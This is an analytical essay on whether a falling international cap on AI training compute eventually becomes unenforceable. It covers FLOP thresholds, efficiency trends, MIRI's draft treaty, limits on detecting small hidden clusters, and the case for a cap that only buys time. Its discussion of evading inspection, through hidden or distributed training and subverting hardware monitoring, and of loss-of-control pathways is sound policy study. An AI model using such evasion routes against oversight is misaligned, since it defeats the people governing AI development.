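# Whether a falling compute cap eventually becomes unenforceable

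## How a falling compute cap works and when it counts as unenforceable

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed an international cap to hold back systems that could cause a catastrophe until someone knows how to build them safely. As training methods improve, a model of a given ability takes less computation every year, so a fixed cap would permit increasingly capable models. The proposals therefore provide for lowering the cap over time. Supporters acknowledge that the computation a dangerous system needs may one day fit on hardware so modest or so scattered that inspectors cannot find it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers the extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card is enough, and thinks that governing AI through computation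 would then probably be infeasible.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its output fits a body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the arithmetic computers use for fractions and very large numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, as distinct from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs 312 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a figure that recurs in the treaty proposals, would keep about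 5,300 of these chips busy for a week, or about a hundred for a year, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

Training compute is useful to regulators for several reasons. It roughly tracks a model's ability, since scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment, relate training compute to the size of a model's errors. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, and a company that rents out the chips can verify it without disclosing the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler add that cheating is hard, because a developer who cuts the compute will generally get a weaker model.

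Cost and hardware matter as much. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips, so a threshold can spare universities and small firms, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres as extremely concentrated. An inspector trying to find a big training run is therefore looking for a building full of expensive equipment from a few suppliers.

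### Why a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better training methods or assemble better data. As it rises, it lowers the compute requirement, which is the minimum training compute needed to reach a given capability at a given date. If a capability requires C FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is C/g^t. A commonly cited value for g is 3, though Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60. If g is 3 and the cap is set at a tenth of today's requirement, the requirement falls to the cap in a little over two years.

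Some capability gains come from compute that the cap doesn't count. Developers can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, train a small model with the help of a large one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these as gaps in compute thresholds. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds in law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler think she misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They agree that the relationship between compute and risk changes, but they expect it to change gradually and want regulators to update the thresholds.

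Efficiency gains alone do not give everyone the most advanced systems. As long as larger runs keep producing better models, the best ones will probably come from a few developers whom governments can regulate through compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. This helps a regulator who monitors the frontier, but it does very little for one who enforces a cap. A cap is meant to keep anyone from reaching a particular level of capability, so the regulator has to consider the least compute with which anyone could reach it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

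### Where the idea of lowering the cap comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, brought the idea to a wide audience in his 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute, and asked governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". The passage gives the reasoning behind a ratchet, a cap that states lower over time and do not raise again, but no starting number or procedure for lowering it.

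*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes giving one international body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. The moratorium for everyone else would also rely on a compute threshold, which the paper describes as effective in the short term, until efficiency gains call for adjustment. It too proposes lowering the threshold, with a monitoring agency overseeing it.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold because, according to the draft, dangerous systems will require less compute over time. The treaty would not require them to lower the threshold, and it would let a future agency lift the moratorium if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build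 such systems safely.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that predate the agreement, because 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed in mid-2025 and the parameters of many were public. As part of wider chip controls, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") must be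 registered and housed in a declared facility. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

A technical body can change these numbers unless the United States or China vetoes the change. In an emergency, the body's director can change them at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. A lasting reduction therefore needs the consent of both countries, whose developers it would constrain most.

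In a separate post, MIRI explains that it would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can establish what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take either, so MIRI set the ceiling slightly below the compute of models it considered safe, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of that margin allows for the one or two years of efficiency gains that MIRI expected before any such agreement could take effect. MIRI still calls the ceiling a gamble. It chose the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

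The 16-chip threshold follows from similar arithmetic. At half their rated speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues judge that few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring, which would have been a reason to set higher thresholds.

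This is a significant concession, because in the most detailed of these drafts the legal limit is already at or below the size that inspectors can reliably detect on the first day. The ban then depends mostly on how long a violation would take, since a hidden 16-chip cluster would need two years to complete a 10^24 run. If efficiency tripled every year despite the research restrictions, then after one year the same cluster could match today's 10^24 run in about eight months, and after two years it could do so in under three months.

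### Thresholds in existing law

Unlike a cap, the compute thresholds already in legislation let a developer train as large a model as it likes, provided that it meets certain duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A reader of MIRI's post notes that California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning. An American executive order of 2023 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also set duties above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the governor vetoed the bill.

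| Training compute | Rule | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft agreement | Advance report, approval, monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft agreement | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft agreement | Ban on all training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Duties for the provider |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | Duties for the developer |

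An outdated number matters more for a cap than for a legal trigger. Heim and Koessler regard a legal trigger as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and they see reasons to move it in either direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. But as chips get cheaper and methods improve, the trigger covers more small developers, and a regulator may want to raise it to focus on the riskier models. Such a filter is still useful if it occasionally misses a model. Advocates of a cap can tolerate far fewer misses, because they believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could be fatal.

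### Three ways for a cap to fail

If a government sets the cap too high, someone can lawfully train a dangerous system in full view of the inspectors. The remedy is to lower the cap, but that is difficult without knowing how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system.

A cap can also fail when it is low enough but violations go undetected. Barnett traces both this failure and the previous one to efficiency gains, which first force governments to lower the threshold for monitored sites and then allow training on small clusters that nobody monitors. Methods for splitting one training run across many sites make this worse, because each site can stay below the registration threshold.

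Finally, inspectors may detect a violation that no government is willing to act on. Barnett treats weak deterrence as a separate way of losing control and classifies it as reversible, whereas he thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. States can become willing to enforce the cap again after a lapse, but they cannot erase knowledge of a training method.

A falling compute cap is properly called unenforceable when inspectors can't detect violations. This happens once the compute needed for a dangerous system drops below the smallest run or site that inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call this smallest detectable size the enforcement breaking point. Governments can keep lowering the cap on paper after that, and the new figure may even be the right one, but compliance will be voluntary.

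*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates how quickly the number of chips a model needs can fall. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10,000 H100s in one year needs only about 1,000 two years later. The table extends this calculation, assuming the length of the run stays the same, and also lists what Scher and colleagues expect of inspectors, based on their judgement rather than trial results.

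| Years elapsed | H100s needed | Kind of site | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Data centre | Probably good |
| 2 | 1,100 | Small data centre | Unclear |
| 4 | 120 | Server room with about 15 eight-chip machines | Close to the range where it "may start to become quite difficult" |
| 6 | 14 | Two machines | Below the draft's registration line |

The time available is the logarithm of the ratio between today's requirement and the breaking point, divided by the logarithm of g, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Because time grows only logarithmically with this ratio, even large improvements in detection add little time. Inspectors who learn to find sites a tenth as large gain about two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and one year if it falls tenfold. An evader can also make do with a smaller site by running it for longer. At the threefold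 rate, tripling the length of a run lets the evader use a given hidden site a year sooner.

Some arms control treaties have banned only what could be detected. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. States could accept that gap because an underground explosion was still only a test. A compute cap that exempted hard-to-detect training runs would allow the run it was meant to prevent.

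## The case that every compute cap expires

Advocates of compute limits concede part of the case against them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that progress in hardware and software will erode many such controls over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, accepts that new techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Both leave open the possibility that governments can keep a cap working by lowering it. The expiry argument denies this, on four premises:

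1. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so the compute requirement for any given capability keeps falling.
2. The hardware available to small actors does not shrink.
3. No detection method reaches every small site, so some amount of computing always escapes inspection.
4. At least one catastrophic capability has no minimum scale above what a hidden site can supply.

If all four hold, the compute requirement for that capability eventually drops below the enforcement breaking point, though the premises don't determine when. The premise about minimum scale is as necessary as the one about progress, because a quantity can fall forever without reaching a particular level. For example, a requirement that moves half the remaining distance towards 10^23 FLOP every year never drops below 10^23.

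Of the four claims, only the one about minimum scale is purely a question of fact, because no government can legislate how little computation a dangerous system needs. Under a cap, whether efficiency gains continue depends partly on policy. Governments can restrict the research, and they may slow it just by restricting compute, since researchers need compute to test new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out. How much hardware small actors hold depends heavily on policy. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards rented computing in large data centres, though he thinks it would be much harder to track down chips that manufacturers have already sold. Detection depends partly on engineering and partly on how much intrusion states will tolerate.

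Lowering the cap enough to cover the smallest users would also block some legitimate work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that of ordinary academic and business work. With the compute of a single biomedical experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaign would also stop the experiment. However, fake images and cloned voices are a long way from superintelligence, so we can infer little from the compute they need about the minimum scale of the systems a cap is meant to prevent.

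### How a dangerous capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how efficiency gains affect different developers. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price-performance of hardware. That budget yields a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Performance here means a technical measurement, such as the model's error on test data. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly as performance rises.

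Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance each year and the largest investors reach levels that no one has reached before.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years. Over four years, algorithms would cut the cost by a factor of 40 and hardware by a factor of 4. Together that is a reduction of about 160-fold, close to the actual fall in cost.

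Only better algorithms loosen a cap counted in FLOP. Cheaper hardware does not change how many FLOP a given capability requires, but it lets a hidden site with a fixed budget perform more operations. The premise that small actors' hardware does not shrink is therefore cautious, because without controls it grows. Pilz and colleagues also note in the 2025 version of their paper that algorithms tend to improve in separate jumps. A regulator who reviews the cap once a year could therefore find that one discovery has already made it too high.

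Pilz and colleagues apply this model to a dangerous capability by imagining a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to develop X because it has the biggest budget, followed by the company and eventually the individual. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the company has X, the large investor has already developed a still more dangerous Capability Y.

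The critical period is the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious or careless actors can obtain it. During this period, the leading developer can warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can tighten controls on other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. The length of the period depends on the gap between the leading developer's budget and those of later actors. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and hardware price-performance doubles every two years, someone with $100,000 could match it after a little under five years.

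The model assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and developers who can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the leading developers' spending has grown much faster than anyone else's, and they have become secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends lengthen the critical period. Publishing an AI model's parameters ends that period at once, and stealing them may end it too.

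Some dangers may also emerge without large developers encountering them first. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar biological design tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons, though they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. The premise about minimum scale looks plausible for a narrow danger of this kind.

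### What a cap does to the early warning

This account assumes that nobody holds the leaders back, but a binding cap changes the order of events. Suppose that Capability X needs ten times the compute the cap allows. The cap prevents anyone from finding X now, though a large developer otherwise could. If the regulator leaves the cap unchanged until the compute needed for X falls to that level, everyone who can afford a run of that size gains access to X at about the same time. If the regulator lowers the cap soon enough, no lawful developer ever trains a model with X, and the first to do so is a violator with strong reasons to keep it secret.

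Either way, the warning that a large developer would have given is gone, along with the more advanced models that might have helped with defence. The regulator also loses information it needs to set the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly measures efficiency gains by grouping models of similar capability and looking for later ones that used less compute than any before them. Both methods need an earlier model that used more compute for comparison. No such model exists for a capability that nobody has yet reached, so the regulator has to extrapolate from weaker systems.

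How much this loss matters depends on the danger. A few years' notice of a model that helps to design pathogens would give governments valuable time to screen DNA orders. Notice of a system that escapes human control may come too late, because advocates of a cap want to prevent such a system from being created in a large developer's data centre at all. Pilz and colleagues warn that compute oversight and defensive tools may both be inadequate against inherently uncontrollable models, and that governments may need ways to restrict development, such as moratoria on specific areas of research.

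### Hooker's objection and what followed

Much of the later debate refers back to Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, no deployed model had reached the American executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Hooker argued that neither that threshold nor the European Union's 10^25 had any scientific justification, and that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for a fixed number to stay valid.

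Hooker's evidence came largely from small models that beat big ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% within two years. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to training compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more data. She also pointed to gains that training compute does not measure, and added that a new architecture could make any threshold irrelevant.

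She still favoured regulating large models, and proposed a threshold that adjusts itself, so that each year regulators examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models as ranked by an index of several risk measures. That could work for a reporting duty but would make a poor cap, because a model's rank among its contemporaries does not show whether it is dangerous. In a year of rapid progress, the permitted 90 per cent could include catastrophic systems. Her evidence of falling requirements therefore supports the expiry argument, and her proposal only weakly counters it.

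One reply is that the largest runs still matter most. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* grants that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but points out that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute, so new risks will probably appear there first. For a cap, though, the least compute that can produce a capability matters as much as the amount that first produced it.

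Later work has shown that a fixed threshold can cover too many models and also miss capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm regulators who have to examine each one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match one above it if its user uses enough compute to run it. However, a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of hardware, they may be possible only in large clusters that inspectors already watch.

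*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some favour them if they are well executed, others oppose them, and a third group would use them only alongside measures closer to the actual risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* leans towards the third position, concluding that controls tied only to training compute will need continual adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do.

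### Barnett's closing window

Barnett asks what could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI, if they ever want to. He assumes a regime like MIRI's draft agreement, whose training threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, but the monitoring becomes harder and more intrusive.

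Algorithmic progress is one of fifteen pathways in his analysis, which he sorts by how hard each would be to undo.

| Reversibility | Pathways to losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Untracked existing hardware; untracked chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
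| Reversible | Subversion of hardware monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

These classes are Barnett's judgements, and he attaches no probabilities to them. He also finds no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it, so a government might learn only afterwards that its cap had expired.

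Barnett doesn't see this as a reason to give up on caps. He works at MIRI, which drafted one, and he wants governments to start tracking chips and building monitoring tools soon, while these can still work. His prediction that compute-based governance would likely become infeasible at some point assumes that algorithmic progress continues "unabated".

Opponents of the expiry argument dispute the condition that progress continues. It may be possible to stop progress even if reversing it is almost impossible. If researchers find no better training methods, the compute requirement stays the same, and a cap that is enforceable at that level remains enforceable as long as small actors' hardware doesn't grow. Barnett's own regime includes restrictions on AI research for this reason, and he thinks governments would need some to restrain AI for more than a few months. In his scheme, the failure of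 those restrictions is one cause of continued progress.

Even a partial slowdown in efficiency gains could delay a cap's expiry by decades. Suppose a dangerous system needs 250 times the compute a hidden site can supply. The gap closes in about five years if the requirement falls threefold a year, but takes about 58 years to close if efficiency improves by 10% a year. The historical rates come from a period in which developers bought more compute every year and faced no cap, so those rates might not continue under one.

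Defenders of the expiry argument can answer that AI systems may also do the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI systems may take over relatively early, and that progress could then accelerate. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that it can run on only a few. If private parties already have copies of models capable of such research when a cap begins, restricting human researchers would do much less to slow the fall in the compute requirement.

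## The case for a cap that only buys time

Someone can accept every premise of the expiry argument and still want a cap. The premises imply that a cap will one day stop working, but they don't settle whether the delay is worthwhile. Advocates of a temporary cap think it is, because people with ten more years to study a dangerous technology should handle its arrival better.

People who want to buy time disagree about how much they need. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety work, as Gan reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises Plan A, a longer scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in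 2040. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they admit that their agreement could fail before the work is finished.

### What the time is for

The cap would buy time mainly for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Scher and colleagues think the field is too young for anyone to say how long success will take. Some developers hope to speed this up by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones are more dangerous to create. A cap also limits how much AI systems can help, because it keeps them near the capability they had already reached.

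Amodei wants time for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments pay for better measurement and prediction of what models can do, and that outsiders examine high-stakes systems. A regulator with better tests could set the cap with less guesswork.

A third use of the time is to develop verification hardware. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon says that current chips already contain most of what they need to report their location and the kind of work they are doing, but lack tamper resistance. A government has to be confident that a rival who owns the chips can't disable the controls, or at least that it would notice if the rival did. One design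 encloses the chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. Such hardware could also make the cap last longer.

Bourgon expects political agreement to take time as well. He would start with something easy to check, such as a promise by the United States and China to prevent the open release of models with dangerous abilities. Advance notice of large training runs and joint accounting of chips could follow. He doubts the two countries have ten or twenty years to do this.

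Yudkowsky has suggested a more radical use of a halt, which is to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment. If that means altering embryos, the first children would need about two decades to grow up, so the halt would have to be very long. Altering embryos would also break the taboo on editing the human germline, which Bourgon cites as evidence that scientists can refrain from using a technology even if nobody monitors every laboratory.

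### Adaptation buffers

The remaining use of the time is defence against misuse. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gives the clearest account of how delay helps, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for roughly what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to malicious actors.

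For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. The buffer grows if dangerous capabilities spread later or if researchers forecast them earlier. She cites trials in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with bioweapons-related tasks.

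Bernardi and colleagues develop the same idea into a general framework. They compare limits on AI capabilities to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to building flood defences. Limits become harder to rely on as the number of capable developers grows. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

Society can intervene at three later points. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and by restricting access to sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the company's servers can reduce the value of what he steals.

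Toner opposes a permanent effort to keep dangerous models from spreading because she thinks it would become invasive and ineffective, but she supports limited measures to delay the spread. A cap could be one of them, but only for capabilities that somebody has already demonstrated, since it removes the early warning of capabilities nobody has demonstrated yet. A cap therefore helps defence most if it begins after a dangerous skill has appeared at the frontier and before small actors can reproduce it. Hacking may already be at this stage. Bourgon says Anthropic's Mythos model seems at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

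People still have to use the time the cap buys. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. With AI, new threats could appear faster than institutions can respond to earlier ones, and some early damage might be irreversible.

### Which dangers allow a defence

Election manipulation is probably the easiest of these dangers to recover from. Platforms can label or remove fabricated material, and in extreme cases a government can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. A cap is a very burdensome way to gain time against such a threat.

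Software is a better case for delay. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair vulnerabilities, but they need time to install the repairs, especially in old industrial equipment. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical infrastructure, but they worry about the period before that, when attackers already have capable models. A cap would shorten that period if defenders used the extra years well.

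Biological weapons are harder to defend against. Scher and colleagues name them as a possible case in which attack is cheap and adequate defence is infeasible. Toner's measures would help a lot by making materials harder to obtain and an outbreak less deadly, but a single successful attack could still kill very many people. Bourgon argues that defence in general has too many things to protect, so governments will also need to control who can train the most dangerous systems.

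Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI. Their remedies include human approval for high-stakes decisions, strict audits, and agencies that remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts. All of these work only while humans can still overrule the AI. Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

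For superintelligence, then, researchers have to find a safe way to build the system in the time the cap buys. Even that may not be enough once the cap has expired, because anyone who builds a superintelligence in secret must also use the safe method. Bernardi and colleagues note that some developers already release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. If an aligned superintelligence costs more or performs less well than an unaligned one, some violators will probably choose the unaligned one. Either the safe method would have to add almost no cost or loss of performance, or a safe system capable of protecting people would have to exist before anyone builds a superintelligence in secret.

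### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the risk depends on preparation. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that every five years of useful preparation halves this risk. After u years of useful preparation, the risk is 20% × 2^(−u/5). Suppose also that a sudden end to the cap, with a rush to use the accumulated chips, multiplies the remaining risk by 1.5.

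| Years of useful preparation | Risk after an orderly end | Risk after a sudden end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 7.5% |

A ten-year cap that ends suddenly still reduces the risk by more than half if people use all ten years to prepare well. If they waste all ten, the world is worse off than without a cap. The cap reduces the risk only if people prepare usefully for at least 29% of the time, or just under three years.

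The example leaves out the chance that someone builds a dangerous system while the cap is in force. If that chance is 0.5% a year and the result is always catastrophic, the total risk after ten useful years and an orderly end to the cap is about 9.6% instead of 5%. Weak enforcement can cancel much of what the researchers achieve.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan builds a fuller model on the same principle. The monthly risk of catastrophe comes from using models of a given capability and from training more capable ones. Safety knowledge S multiplies both risks by e^(−S). A pause removes the training risk but not the risk from existing models. In Gan's main scenario, the final model's risk without protection is 57 times the proposed limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This takes at least 17 months with every chip devoted to safety, or about 34 if the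 research is half as productive as assumed. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Gan also distinguishes a pause in which all computing capacity goes to customers from one in which the capacity freed by the pause goes to safety research. A legal limit on training compute permits either. Companies that can't train larger models may sell more access to their existing ones, so a government that wants useful preparation will probably have to require it or pay for it.

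Delay also has drawbacks that the calculation ignores. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that, if we consider only people who already exist, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because they may die of old age while they wait. That conclusion depends on setting aside future generations, who are a large part of why many advocates want a cap. Enforcement also takes effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The benefits of a temporary cap would have to justify a comparable effort within a limited period.

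### Compute overhang

The multiplier of 1.5 stands for a compute overhang, which is computing capacity or methods that build up unused during a halt and would allow a sudden jump when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* holds that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if progress can catch up with where it would have been and either the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, a two-year cap delays all later progress by two years.

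Under Gan's assumptions, computing capacity doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing used for it. After a one-year pause, a developer has four times the capacity. If it devotes the same share to research as before, it advances twice as fast at a given level of capability. After two years, it advances four times as fast. A fixed multiplier may therefore understate the risk after a long cap. If five years of accumulation multiply the risk by 1.5 and ten years by 2.25, ten useful years reduce the 20% risk only to 11.25%.

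Past technologies offer little support for a full catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good example, though the land speed record came closest. Progress on the record stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engines kept improving. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly from 1963, though it never quite returned to its old trend.

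The investigation suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists suspended all experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and reduces demand for the equipment the technology uses.

These reasons apply only partly to an expiring cap. Political inertia can keep a law in force, but it can't stop violations that inspectors can't detect. And if the cap restricts only training, companies will still buy chips to serve customers, so hardware should keep improving, much as jet engines did for aircraft. A better reason to expect slow recovery seems to be that investors and researchers leave. AI Impacts adds that developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a cap denies them that experience. A partial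 catch-up therefore seems more likely than a complete one.

An overhang can consist of methods as well as chips. Researchers who can't use more compute might look for ways to do more with less, which would bring the cap's expiry closer and leave powerful techniques ready to use when it ends. AI Impacts doubts that this effect is large, because developers already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms and some improvements only become apparent or worthwhile at a larger scale. However, researchers with a fixed compute budget may pursue unusual ideas that nobody would try if they could buy more chips instead.

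### Cautious developers and their lead

Careful developers might also lose their lead under a cap, since rivals catch up if one country halts alone. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months after a halt by the United States. In Gan's agreement model, a rival that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

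An international cap avoids most of this loss because it binds the rivals too. But weaker developers can still advance as far as the cap, so the leaders may have more close competitors when it ends. A careful company with a year's lead can delay a release for testing, but it would risk being overtaken if it had five equals.

A cap becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate, even while everyone complies. In Gan's model, a country that secretly resumes development at the start of a mutual pause needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs fewer than six, because it has more chips. The other side then has less time to detect the breach and respond, so it must pay for more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. An overhang can cause a cap to collapse and also make the collapse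 more dangerous.

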